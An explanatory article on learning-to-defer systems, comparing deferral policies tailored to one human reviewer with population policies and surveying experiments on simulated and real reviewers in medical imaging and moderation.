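# When to tailor an AI system's deferral policy to one reviewer

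## What it means to tailor deferral to one reviewer

Learning to defer is a machine learning method in which a machine decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human reviewer, whom most technical papers call the "expert". The deferral policy is the rule that determines which of them decides each case. The usual applications are medical images and social media posts, because there are too many of both for people to judge them all, and machines still make mistakes on them that some people would not.

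Any deferral policy rests on an assumption about how good the reviewer is. The assumption can describe one named person or reviewers on average, and that choice may change whether the AI system or the reviewer decides a given case.

Suppose a hospital uses software to read chest X-rays. For most images, the software returns a finding and no doctor looks again. It sends the rest to a radiologist without a finding. If the software does badly on images showing tubes or pacemakers, and the radiologist on duty does well on them, perhaps because she knows the patients' histories, the software should send her those images. If the radiologist on the next shift does even worse on them than the software, deferring to that radiologist would add errors. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) simulates a radiologist like the first and describes machine triage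 as an intermediate step towards automating the reading of X-rays.

Content moderation works in a similar way on a much larger scale. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, last updated in October 2023, the company removes millions of violating posts and accounts every day, mostly automatically. Where its software can analyse a post, Meta lets the software decide whether to act on it, and human reviewers take the potentially most harmful content first. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a further move towards AI, combined with human judgment. Ordering the queue by potential harm is sensible, but it doesn't account for whether the person who opens the next post will judge it correctly. A moderator who grew up with a particular slang may understand a post written in it better than any classifier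 does, while her colleague may understand it less well.

### The classifier, the rejector and their joint loss

A deferral system has two trained parts. The classifier predicts the answer (pneumonia or not, hate speech or not). The rejector takes the same case as input and returns 0 to keep the classifier's answer or 1 to leave the decision to the reviewer.

In 1957 and 1970, long before deferral was tailored to a reviewer, C. K. Chow analysed machines that decline to answer. In the tradition that followed, a machine withholds its answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, regardless of who takes the rejected case or how well they handle it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included the reviewer in the calculation and called the result learning to defer. They gave the example of a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment and has low confidence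 in those cases. The older approach passes them to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting these melanomas, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess.

They also proved that the older approach loses nothing if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, because the two ways of training then have the same objective, given a suitable fixed penalty for passing. So knowledge about the reviewer helps only because people are better at some kinds of case than at others. Mozannar and Sontag later observed this in simulated chest X-ray reading. A policy that modelled the radiologist did better than one that used only the machine's confidence when the radiologist's accuracy varied across kinds of image, but not when it was 70% on every kind.

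Madras and colleagues also simulated a reviewer whose accuracy varied with defendants' age. The reviewer judged whether defendants would reoffend, and they flipped 30% of its decisions on people below the average age. The reviewer was less accurate overall than the machine. The trained system passed it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations beat both the machine alone and the reviewer alone.

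To train such a system one needs a single number to minimise. Write x for a case, y for its true answer, h(x) for the classifier's answer, m for the reviewer's answer and r(x) for the rejector's output. The joint loss is

L(h, r) = average over cases of { (1 − r(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · [m ≠ y] }

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two terms is ever active, the one for whoever made the decision. L is therefore the share of cases that machine and reviewer together get wrong, and 1 − L is the team accuracy. The share of cases with r(x) = 0, which the machine decides itself, is the coverage.

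An error count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag supplied a smooth substitute loss and proved that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the error count. They add a "defer" output to the classifier, alongside the outputs for the possible answers. On each training case, the loss pushes up the output for the true answer, and also the "defer" output if the reviewer got that case right. On a new case, the system defers when the "defer" output is at least as high as all the others.

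Training thus uses only a record of whether the reviewer was right or wrong on cases with known answers. Whether the policy is for one person or for everybody depends on whose decisions are in that record. Collecting them also accounts for a good part of the expense, since somebody has to make each decision.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can change the classifier as well. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, a classifier too simple to fit both, and a reviewer who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone does badly on both groups, while one trained jointly fits the smaller group well at the expense of the larger. Over 200 similar, randomly generated problems, the best variant of their joint method beat a pair of separately trained models by 6.4 percentage points on average. If the reviewer is replaced, however, the classifier will have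 learned least about the cases she handled well, and her replacement may not handle them well.

### The optimal rule and its two versions

If both sides' chances of being right were known exactly, the best policy would be simple. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the joint loss is smallest when the system defers under this condition:

P(reviewer is right | x) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | x)

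The decision to defer should depend on the reviewer's accuracy as well as the machine's confidence. A machine that is 60% confident should decide the case itself if the reviewer would be right only 55% of the time, but a machine that is 90% confident should defer to a reviewer who would be right 95% of the time.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) calls the comparison Chow's rule and applies it to a trained classifier that is left unchanged. The system defers when the machine's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by more than a set threshold, which keeps it from deferring too often. This is attractive for a clinic with changing staff, because a new reviewer requires a new rejector but no change to the classifier.

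The right-hand side of the rule concerns the machine and is the same whoever is on duty. The left-hand side depends on what "the reviewer" refers to. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, wrote out both readings:

- Under a tailored policy, the system defers when this particular reviewer's chance of being right on x is at least the machine's.
- Under a population policy, it defers when the average of that chance over all reviewers is at least the machine's.

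The idea of fitting a deferral policy to a population of reviewers has been around from the start. Madras and colleagues thought it unnecessary to collect decisions from one specific person, since research suggested that people share common trends in how they decide, and a model trained on some decision-makers might carry over to others. Mozannar and Sontag otherwise wanted the model to adapt to its expert, but in one experiment on small photographs they in effect trained a population policy. For each picture, the "reviewer's" answer was drawn at random from those of about fifty crowdworkers. This composite reviewer was right 95.2% of the time (97.8% on horses, 91.0% on cats), and the model and reviewer together reached 96.3%. A policy fitted to an average reviewer can therefore work quite well when people find the same things hard.

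Tailor and colleagues proposed an adaptive policy, in which one trained system adjusts to whoever is present after seeing a few of that person's past decisions. A hospital with several reviewers on duty at once could instead use the rule in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026). The machine keeps a case if it is at least as likely to be right as each reviewer, and otherwise sends the case to the reviewer most likely to be right. Choosing among reviewers requires more than one on duty, though, and a night shift often has only one.

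A tailored policy is better than an untailored one only for the reviewer it describes. Mismatch is the use of a policy fitted to one reviewer when another is deciding, or when the same reviewer's accuracy has changed. The system then keeps cases that the current reviewer would have got right and hands over cases that it would have got right itself. Tailor and colleagues mention that this can happen in radiology when a doctor from a neighbouring hospital fills in during a staff shortage, a new colleague joins, or a radiologist who supplied training data falls ill and performs worse.

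A policy tailored to one reviewer can stop fitting even if that reviewer stays, because a reviewer's accuracy can change over time, which is called drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) adds a time index to the deferral rule, so that the system compares the machine with the reviewer's chance of being right at that point in the working day. If a radiologist tires over a ten-hour shift, a policy fitted to her mornings may not suit her evenings.

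### How much accuracy tailoring can add

For now, we ignore mismatch and assume that the right reviewer is always on duty. We sort the cases into types, numbered k, where wₖ is the share of all cases that belong to type k. On that type, the machine has accuracy aₖ and a reviewer has accuracy qₖ, which varies from one reviewer to another. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) used the same kind of sorting for their analysis in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* and noted that it loses no generality, since there can be any number of types.

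Under a tailored policy the better of the two decides, so the team's accuracy on type k is max(aₖ, qₖ). Averaged over the reviewers, each counted by the share of cases he or she covers, that comes to mean[max(aₖ, qₖ)]. A population policy must treat type k in one way for everybody. Keeping the type gives aₖ and deferring it gives mean[qₖ], so the best available result is max(aₖ, mean[qₖ]). The average gain from tailoring is the difference, summed over types:

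gain = Σₖ wₖ · { mean[max(aₖ, qₖ)] − max(aₖ, mean[qₖ]) }

This is never negative. For each reviewer, max(aₖ, qₖ) is at least as large as both aₖ and qₖ, so its average over reviewers is at least the larger of mean[aₖ] and mean[qₖ].

The gain from tailoring can easily be zero. If no reviewer beats the machine on type k, the population and tailored policies both keep the type and score aₖ. If every reviewer is at least as good as the machine, both policies defer and score mean[qₖ]. The overall gain is zero when one of these conditions holds on every type, though it need not be the same condition each time. Tailoring helps only on types where some reviewers are better than the machine and others are worse. If the population policy keeps those cases, tailoring improves the score by deferring to the stronger reviewers. If the population policy defers, tailoring improves the score by keeping the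 cases that would have gone to the weaker reviewers.

Differences among reviewers matter to a deferral policy only where some reviewers are more accurate than the machine and others are less accurate. If the machine scores 0.86 on some type, tailoring gains nothing for two reviewers who score 0.60 and 0.84, because the machine is more accurate than both. For two who score 0.85 and 0.87, tailoring helps, but only by half a percentage point on that type. For given reviewers, the gain on a type is largest when the machine's accuracy equals their average, and it is then half their mean distance from that average.

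The formula gives what decision theorists call the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning an unknown fact before choosing. Here the unknown fact is who the reviewer is and how good that person is at each type. The formula is therefore an upper limit on the gain from tailoring. A real tailored policy relies on a limited record of decisions, so it will sometimes misjudge whether the reviewer is better than the machine at a given type. It can in principle perform worse than the population policy, even when the reviewer is the person it was tailored to.

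Donahue and colleagues proved that a team cannot have a lower average loss than both of its members if one member is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Whether tailoring helps is a different question, because tailoring can help even when no team beats both of its members. Suppose one reviewer is better than the machine on every type of case and another is worse on every type. Neither can form a team with the machine that has a lower average loss than its better member, but it still helps to know which reviewer is working, because the first should get all the cases and the second none.

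Their example also shows that average errors alone don't determine how well a doctor and an algorithm perform together. They imagined doctors who grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm that is off by 0.5. The doctors see the algorithm's output and rely on it to a fixed extent for each of two equally common kinds of patient. When errors differed moderately between the two kinds, doctor and algorithm together were off by 0.53 grades on average. When errors differed more but had the same averages, they were off by 0.45, which is better than either alone. A deferral policy that assigned each kind of patient to whichever was more accurate for that kind would reduce these errors to 0.425 and 0.275.

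### A worked example with two reviewers

In this invented example, case types A and B are equally common, and the machine is right on 86% of each. Reviewer 1 is right on 95% of type A cases and 75% of type B. Reviewer 2 is right on 75% of type A cases and 95% of type B. The reviewers share the work equally.

On each type, the reviewers' average accuracy is 0.85, just under the machine's 0.86. A population policy therefore defers nothing, and the team accuracy is 0.86. A policy tailored to Reviewer 1 defers type A and leaves type B to the machine, for a team accuracy of (0.95 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.905. The opposite policy gives the same team accuracy with Reviewer 2. If Reviewer 2 works under Reviewer 1's policy, however, type A still goes to the human, whose accuracy on it is now 0.75, and the team accuracy drops to (0.75 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.805.

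Tailoring yields 45 more correct decisions per thousand cases than the population policy when the match is right, and 55 fewer when it is wrong. A manager who compared the two reviewers by their overall scores would miss this, since both score 0.85.

The result depends heavily on how good the machine is. In the table below, the reviewers are the same in every row, and each policy is the best one for that row's machine.

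| Machine's accuracy on both types | Population policy | Tailored policy, right reviewer | Tailored policy, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 0.86 | 0.860 | 0.905 | 0.805 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.960 |

A machine at 0.70 is worse than both reviewers at everything, so every policy defers every case and tailoring makes no difference. At 0.96 the machine beats both reviewers even at what they do best, so tailoring no longer brings any gain and a mismatch no longer poses any danger. Improving the machine can therefore create a reason to tailor and later remove it.

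The last row is for a rejector that is refitted when the better machine arrives. If Reviewer 1's old policy stays in place, type A still goes to the human. The team then scores 0.955 with Reviewer 1, slightly less than the machine alone, and 0.855 with Reviewer 2.

Mozannar and Sontag simulated two moderators similar to these, on about 25,000 tweets that the system had to label as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The first moderator was right on 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of the others, and the second was right on 90% and 75% respectively. The machine alone was right 88.3% of the time. The first moderator scored 84.3% alone and 92.9% in a team with the machine, and the second scored 80.4% alone and 90.4% in a team.

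Those improvements measure what deferral adds over a machine or a moderator working alone, so they shouldn't be credited to tailoring. A moderator who was equally good on both groups of tweets also improved, from 89.8% alone to 93.4% in the team. The rejector can separate easy tweets from hard ones within each group, which helps with any competent moderator. The gain from tailoring is the difference between using a policy for this moderator and using one for the average moderator, and it may be a small part of the total.

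### What decides whether the gain is worth having

The formula assumes that the right reviewer is always present, that her accuracies are known and that all errors are equally bad. Real workplaces are less obliging. The experiments in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) start from the observation that experts differ both in accuracy and in when one can consult them, and that workload, fatigue and changes in the subject matter shift both over time. A clinic or a platform that wants to decide between the two policies has to find out:

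- how much its reviewers differ, and on how many cases the differences cross the machine's accuracy;
- how often staff change or drift, and so what share of the work would fall under mismatch;
- how many labels each reviewer must supply on cases with known answers before anyone can estimate her strengths;
- what it costs to retrain the policy for a new reviewer or a new machine, and how long the old policy stays in use meanwhile;
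- how severe the failures are, since a wrong deferral may leave an offensive joke online or may send a patient with cancer home.

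## Simulated reviewers who differ by a known amount

Researchers who simulate reviewers can choose how much they differ, which a hospital can't do with its radiologists. Tailor and colleagues tested their adaptive policy on simulated reviewers, varying a single number that changed them from specialists to near-copies of one another. Their experiments are the most direct test of how different reviewers have to be before it helps to know who is on duty. The results need careful reading, though, because the same number also changes how good the reviewers are.

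### How an adaptive policy works

In an ordinary deferral system, the rejector receives only the case. In an adaptive one, it also receives a description of the reviewer. That could be a few facts, such as years in practice and certificates, but somebody would have to know which facts matter. Tailor and colleagues used past decisions instead:

1. The reviewer supplies a context set. Each entry consists of a case, its true answer and the answer she gave. A radiologist could produce one by diagnosing a few old images before her shift.
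2. A neural network called the encoder turns each entry into a list of numbers, and the system averages these lists into one summary of the reviewer.
3. The rejector combines the summary with the features of the new case and returns a deferral score.
4. The system compares this score with the classifier's scores for the possible answers and defers or decides as usual.

Write d₁ to d_B for the B entries in the context set and γ for the encoder. The summary is then

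ψ = (γ(d₁) + … + γ(d_B)) / B

and the deferral score is a function of the case x and the summary ψ, whereas the classifier's scores depend on x alone.

Training applies Mozannar and Sontag's loss to the decisions of a group of reviewers. When a reviewer gets a case right, the loss raises the deferral score given that reviewer's context set. The encoder thus learns to predict from a few dozen decisions where a reviewer will be right. When a new reviewer arrives, the system runs their context set through the encoder once, without any retraining.

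Averaging gives every past decision the same weight, which is a drawback when a reviewer is mediocre overall but very good at recognising cars. Tailor and colleagues therefore added an attention mechanism, which compares the new case with each case in the context set and gives more weight to similar ones. When the new case is a picture of a car, the reviewer's earlier decisions on cars count most.

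One experiment tested attention on simulated reviewers whose skills were narrower than the labels. The machine had to sort photographs into 20 broad groups, but each reviewer was reliable only on certain subgroups, as if someone knew roses and tulips but not orchids. Attention did better than plain averaging in this experiment.

Fine-tuning, a simpler way to adapt, starts from a trained population policy and adjusts the last layers of the classifier and the rejector in a few small steps, using the new reviewer's context set. The baseline was the unadapted population policy. Its training weights the "defer" output by the share of reviewers who got a case right, rather than by whether a single reviewer did, so a case that seven out of ten got right pushes up that output with a weight of 0.7.

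On 5,000 images, the population policy took 10 seconds, the encoder 15 and fine-tuning 248. Fine-tuning took so long because the simulation drew a new reviewer for every eight images, so the system had to adapt 625 times, at about 0.4 seconds each. A clinic would adapt only once per shift. The encoder is slower mainly in training, where each pass through the data took nearly four times as long as for the population policy.

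### Three reviewers and three clusters of points

Before turning to images, Tailor and colleagues ran a small simulation with points on a plane. Each of two clusters contained a single class, so even a straight-line classifier could get them right. A third cluster was an even mix of two classes, so the classifier could do no better than chance there. The three reviewers were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, wherever the point lay.

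The population policy used the same boundary for every reviewer, so it deferred too many points to the worst reviewer and too few to the best. With a context set of 60 points, the adaptive policy deferred the whole mixed cluster to the best reviewer and nothing to the worst.

The formula for the gain from tailoring shows that the benefit comes from the mixed cluster. The machine is right half the time there and the reviewers average 58.7%, so an ideal population policy would defer the whole cluster and score 0.587. An ideal tailored policy would score (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.75. If the clusters are equally common and the reviewers share the work equally, tailoring adds 5.4 percentage points to team accuracy.

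All of that comes from the reviewer who is right 1% of the time. The other two are more accurate than a coin toss, so an ideal policy treats them alike. The population policy deferred too little to the best reviewer because of a flaw in its training. The average reviewer was already accurate enough to justify deferring the whole cluster.

The worst reviewer is also an odd choice for a simulation, because with only two classes, reversing the answers of someone who is wrong 99% of the time would make them right 99% of the time. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works, but it provides little evidence about any staff that a hospital would employ.

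### Photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions

The main experiments used three collections of images: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), German traffic signs (43 classes) and HAM10000 (seven kinds of skin lesion). Each simulated reviewer was always right on its speciality, which was one class for photographs and lesions and five classes for traffic signs. On images from other classes, the reviewer was right with a probability that Tailor and colleagues called the overlap, and otherwise guessed at random. They varied the overlap from 0.1 to 0.95.

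They trained the systems on ten reviewers. For the test, they replaced five of these with new reviewers and drew one of the ten at random for each image. The context sets held 50 cases for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. The encoder used plain averaging, without attention.

At low overlap, reviewers were right on more of the deferred cases under the adaptive policy than under the population policy, and team accuracy was higher. The encoder helped more than fine-tuning. The gap between the two policies narrowed as overlap rose, which makes sense because the population policy's description of the average reviewer then fits everyone.

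A cap on the number of deferred cases made the result less reliable. On traffic signs and skin lesions, the encoder performed as well as the population policy across a range of caps when the overlap was 0.1, but not when it was 0.4 or 0.8. This matters for a clinic whose doctors can take only a fixed number of cases.

Tailor and colleagues published team accuracy only as curves. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) reran the simulation on four kinds of medical image in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* and reported the numbers. Each cell below gives the adaptive policy's score first and the population policy's second.

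| Images | Overlap 0.2 | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Blood cells | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Retinal scans | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Liver tumours | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

The adaptive policy's advantage is 5 to 18 percentage points at an overlap of 0.2 and at most 3 at 0.8. For skin lesions, a reviewer at an overlap of 0.8 is right on 100% of cases inside the speciality and 83% outside it, counting lucky guesses. With that 17-point difference, the adaptive policy's advantage in team accuracy is about one point. At an overlap of 0.5, the difference is 43 points and the advantage is three points. Reviewers therefore had to differ a lot before the adaptive policy did much better.

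Even these figures probably overstate the adaptive policy's advantage for a clinic with one doctor on duty. Strong and colleagues had several reviewers available at once, and their system sent each case to the one with the highest deferral score. They also averaged team accuracy over every possible deferral rate, from no cases to all of them. When the system defers every case, a policy that can tell reviewers apart still benefits from choosing the right specialist, whereas with a single reviewer both policies would score the same.

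### Why the gap is widest among the weakest reviewers

The overlap changes the reviewers' average accuracy as well as the differences between them. A CIFAR-10 reviewer with an overlap of 0.1 is right on 19% of images outside the speciality and on 27% overall. With an overlap of 0.95, the figures are 95.5% and 96%. In these experiments, the reviewers who differ most from each other are therefore also the least accurate.

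An ideal policy would gain very little from knowing which reviewer is on duty if every reviewer is poor outside their own specialty. Suppose there are ten reviewers, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and the machine correctly gives a blurry image a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. With an overlap of 0.1, the cat specialist is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.676, the dog specialist with probability 0.514, and everybody else with probability 0.19. Only the cat specialist beats the machine's 0.6, by 7.6 percentage points, and she is on duty a tenth of the time, so tailoring gains less than one percentage point on such images.

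With an overlap of 0.5, the cat and dog specialists both beat the machine, and tailoring gains 3.5 points. At 0.95, everybody beats it and the gain is zero. So with one reviewer on duty, the ideal gain on images like this is largest at intermediate overlap, yet Tailor and colleagues found the widest gap at the lowest overlap. Their population policy was probably far from ideal there and deferred to people who were usually wrong.

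A similar experiment supports this reading. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) compared the same kinds of policy on CIFAR-10, using a deliberately weak classifier with 76.3% accuracy. Each reviewer was always right on some of the ten classes and always wrong on the rest. The table gives the team's accuracy minus the classifier's, in percentage points.

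| Classes each reviewer knows | Adaptive policy, plain averaging | Adaptive policy, attention | Fine-tuning | Population policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −12.3 | −11.8 |
| 5 | +4.4 | +4.9 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
| 8 | +12.9 | +12.7 | +9.4 | +9.3 |

With reviewers who knew two classes, the adaptive policy beat the population policy by 8 to 11 points, but both did worse than a machine that never defers. The better decision would be to leave these reviewers out, which a manager who compared only the two policies would miss. With reviewers who knew eight classes, who are closer to the staff someone might hire, the adaptive policy beat the population policy by about 3.5 points.

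The middle row gives the strongest support for adapting. With reviewers who were right half the time overall, the team did worse than the machine alone under the population policy and better than it under the adaptive policy. Fine-tuning did no better than the population policy in two of the three rows and only 0.1 points better in the other, so a context set is of little use without a good way of learning from it.

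### When the context set is missing

Eventually a reviewer will arrive without a context set. A fine-tuned system then remains a population policy, because it has nothing to tune on. The encoder has no such fallback, because its training never included an empty context set. Tailor and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 by giving the rejector a row of zeros in place of the encoder's summary. Coverage rose to nearly 99%, meaning the system handled almost every case without deferring.

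They consider this safe because they think a system that knows nothing about the reviewer shouldn't defer, but its safety depends on how good the reviewers are. Their appendix describes the test as using the most diverse reviewers but gives an overlap of 0.95, which in the main experiments means nearly identical reviewers who are right 96% of the time. Refusing to defer to such reviewers would lose good decisions. If the overlap was really 0.1, the average reviewer was right on only 27% of images, and the system was right not to defer.

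The population policy seems a better default for a clinic than either extreme. Tailor and colleagues also suggest training a population policy as a backup for reviewers who have no context set.

### How new the new reviewers were

The simulation tests adaptation to new reviewers, but these closely resembled the reviewers used in training. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and each reviewer specialises in one, so only ten different reviewers are possible at a given overlap. For skin lesions there are only seven. Ten training reviewers will have covered many of these profiles, so the encoder often only had to recognise a profile it had seen in training. Traffic signs are a harder test, since there are more than 960,000 ways to choose five classes out of 43. Even there, every new reviewer was generated in the same way as the training reviewers, and in the rerun by Strong and colleagues the advantage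 over the population policy almost disappeared when the new reviewers had specialities that were missing from the training group.

The simulated reviewers' skills are also unusually easy to detect. A reviewer's accuracy depends only on the class of the image and drops sharply outside the speciality. With an overlap of 0.1, a CIFAR-10 context set of 50 images contains about five from the reviewer's own class. The reviewer labels all of these correctly and most of the other 45 or so incorrectly. A real doctor's strengths would be less pronounced and might depend on image quality or on how rare the condition is.

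Real people also tend to struggle with the same images as each other, often ones that are hard for the machine too. The simulated reviewers are as accurate on a blurry photo of a cat as on a clear one, which makes deferral look more useful than it would if the reviewer and the machine made mistakes on the same images.

Finally, the context set always matched the current reviewer's behavior. The simulated reviewers never got tired or improved, and none worked under a colleague's name. The experiments therefore measure how well a system adapts when it has accurate information about the reviewer, but they do not test what happens when that information is out of date.

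### One model with an output for each reviewer

A clinic with a stable staff could do without context sets. It could train one model with an output for each possible answer and each named reviewer. With ten diagnoses and eight doctors, the model would have eighteen outputs. If only Dr Lee is on duty, the system compares the best diagnosis score with Dr Lee's output and ignores the outputs for the other seven doctors. All the tailored policies share one classifier. However, a new doctor has no output until somebody adds one and trains it.

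Strong and colleagues included such a model in their comparison. On skin lesions it scored 0.64, 0.76 and 0.87 at the three levels of overlap, slightly below the population policy, even though its training data recorded who made each decision.

One possible reason is a problem in how these models learn. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, showed that the usual training method weakens the classifier as the number of reviewers grows. In principle a bigger pool can't hurt, because an ideal policy could ignore the additional people. In practice the standard loss rewards the true answer and also every reviewer who got the case right, and all these outputs compete for shares of a total of 1. If answer y has probability P(y | x) and the reviewers' chances of being right on the case add up to A, training drives the share of that answer towards

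P(y | x) / (1 + A)

If an image is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the shares for cat and dog are 0.39 and 0.17 with one reviewer. With twenty reviewers, A is 16 and the shares shrink to 0.041 and 0.018. Cat still has the larger share, but the difference drops from 0.22 to 0.02, and a model that learns from limited data can easily get the order wrong, a problem Liu and colleagues call underfitting.

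They measured the damage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated reviewers who each specialised in a few dog breeds. As the pool grew from 4 to 20 reviewers, the team's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% under the standard loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% under a common alternative. They found the same pattern with real annotators. On MiceBone, a set of biomedical images, the standard method's error rose from 15.2% with two annotators to 16.7% with eight. On another set, Chaoyang, it rose from 1.3% to 3.4%.

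Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one reviewer per training case, the correct one with the highest current score. The denominator in the formula then never exceeds 2, however many reviewers there are. With PiCCE added to the standard loss, the error was 41.3% with 20 dog specialists and 13.4% with eight MiceBone annotators.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* points out a drawback of this remedy. When several reviewers get a case right, PiCCE raises the score of one and lowers the scores of the others. A reviewer who happens to start slightly ahead keeps being chosen, and a specialist in something rare may never be chosen. In a simulation designed to test this, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other reviewers also got right. This matters for tailoring because a tailored policy should be able to use such a specialist's strengths.

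The same paper proposes removing the competition entirely by training the classifier as if there were no reviewers and giving each reviewer a separate output that estimates only that person's chance of being right. On CIFAR-10, with simulated reviewers whose skills largely overlapped, this model's accuracy stayed at about 0.92 for pools of 8, 16 and 32, while the classifier alone scored about 0.91. PiCCE was just as stable but scored only 0.86, and an earlier method fell from 0.86 to 0.78 as the pool grew. The separated model also had the highest team accuracy with pools of 5, 10 and 20 real annotators.

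The adaptive policy of Tailor and colleagues also largely avoids this underfitting. Its loss compares the possible answers with one reviewer's deferral score at a time, so the denominator is at most 2 for any number of reviewers. The separated design has a practical advantage for a hospital that prefers named outputs. If the shared image network stays fixed, the hospital can add a doctor by fitting one new output to her decisions, without changing the classifier or the other doctors' outputs.

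## Fitting the policy to a new reviewer from a few labelled cases

When a new doctor joins a hospital that tailors its deferral policy to each doctor, the hospital has no record of where she is better than the machine. To find out, it must have her decide some cases whose true answers it already knows. Each decision is a label and takes some of her time. Researchers have spent several years trying to reduce the labels and retraining needed. They have made a lot of progress with simulated reviewers whose strengths follow a simple pattern, but the evidence on real people is thinner and less encouraging.

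### Early attempts with individual people

Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, tried to fit Mozannar and Sontag's method to individuals. They trained a separate model to predict whether a person will get a case right, first on decisions pooled from many people and then, for twice as long, on one person's decisions. They then used this model to fill in predictions for unlabelled cases, and trained the classifier and rejector on the enlarged data. Each new person therefore required a full round of training.

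The first test used ten simulated drivers, each with their own typical trip time and slowdown in rain and darkness. The car could drive itself or hand over to the driver, and the aim was a short trip. Fine-tuning on 128 trips by one driver cut the average trip by 30 seconds. Knowing the driver's true averages would have cut it by two and a half minutes, so fine-tuning achieved a fifth of the possible gain. The median barely changed, and most of the improvement came from a few outliers for which the general policy had done very badly.

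Raman and Yee then tested the CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated reviewers who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Fine-tuning on 250 labels from each reviewer made the system better at predicting that reviewer's mistakes, especially when the reviewer knew few classes, but it didn't consistently improve team accuracy. With eleven real people and 100 labels from each, fine-tuning didn't consistently improve even the predictions. When the predictions did improve, team accuracy also rose in 75% of cases.

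Raman and Yee suspect that real people's strengths are too nuanced for this kind of fine-tuning. The people who labelled these photographs were also right about 95% of the time on average, so 100 labels contain roughly five mistakes, which is far too few to show which of the ten classes a person is weak on.

One way to get more out of each label is to learn as much as possible without the reviewer. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) split the work into three steps:

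1. They train an image model on the true answers alone, which gives a description of each image without any input from the reviewer.
2. Using these descriptions, they train a predictor of the reviewer's skill on her few labels, and also on images that she never labelled.
3. The predictor fills in her likely decisions on the remaining images, and an ordinary deferral method trains on the real and artificial decisions together.

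Hemmer and colleagues tested this on photographs with simulated reviewers and on chest X-rays with decisions by real radiologists, using a panel of radiologists' answers as the correct ones. With six of a radiologist's decisions per class, every deferral method they tested did better on the X-rays than either the machine or the radiologist working alone. If the task is to decide whether one finding is present, there are two classes, so the radiologist would need to read twelve images, which could be done in a morning.

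That saving is impressive, but it is measured against baselines with no deferral. A policy fitted to the average radiologist might also have beaten both baselines. The method also needs a separate predictor for each reviewer, and Ramgolam and colleagues object that this takes a lot of resources for a large staff and makes no use of what similar reviewers have in common.

### One model that fills in labels for a whole staff

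The adaptive policy of Tailor and colleagues needs no retraining for a new reviewer, but its initial training uses reviewers' decisions on the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten reviewers would have to make 500,000 decisions. Ramgolam and colleagues replaced nearly all of these with pseudo-labels, a model's guesses at what a reviewer would have decided.

A single model takes any reviewer's context set and a new image, and predicts whether that reviewer would get the image right. To learn from images the reviewer hasn't judged, the model first makes this prediction for a slightly altered copy of the image. If its confidence is at least 95%, the prediction becomes the training label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

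The finished model then assigns each training example a pseudo-label for each reviewer. The pseudo-label is the true answer if the model predicts that the reviewer would be right, and a randomly chosen wrong answer otherwise. An adaptive policy trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were real decisions.

Each of the ten simulated reviewers was right on about four fifths of the classes and wrong on all the others. Five of them were newcomers, described by context sets of 50 cases. All the deferring systems were trained on pseudo-labels. The table shows team accuracy in per cent.

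| Images | Real labels per reviewer | Machine alone | Population policy | Fine-tuning | Adaptive policy, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 100 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
| Traffic signs | 86 | 74.8 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

The adaptive policy beat the population policy by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The smallest number of labels used on CIFAR-10 was 20 per reviewer, or two per class. With 50 labels per reviewer, the system closed most of the gap to a system trained on every reviewer's true decisions, and with 100 it nearly matched that system.

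These reviewers are about as easy to learn as possible, because each is either always right or always wrong on a class, so one label per class reveals the whole pattern. But a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on a class will get both of two cases right with probability 0.64, one with probability 0.32 and neither with probability 0.04, so two labels could put the same reviewer's accuracy at 100%, 50% or 0%.

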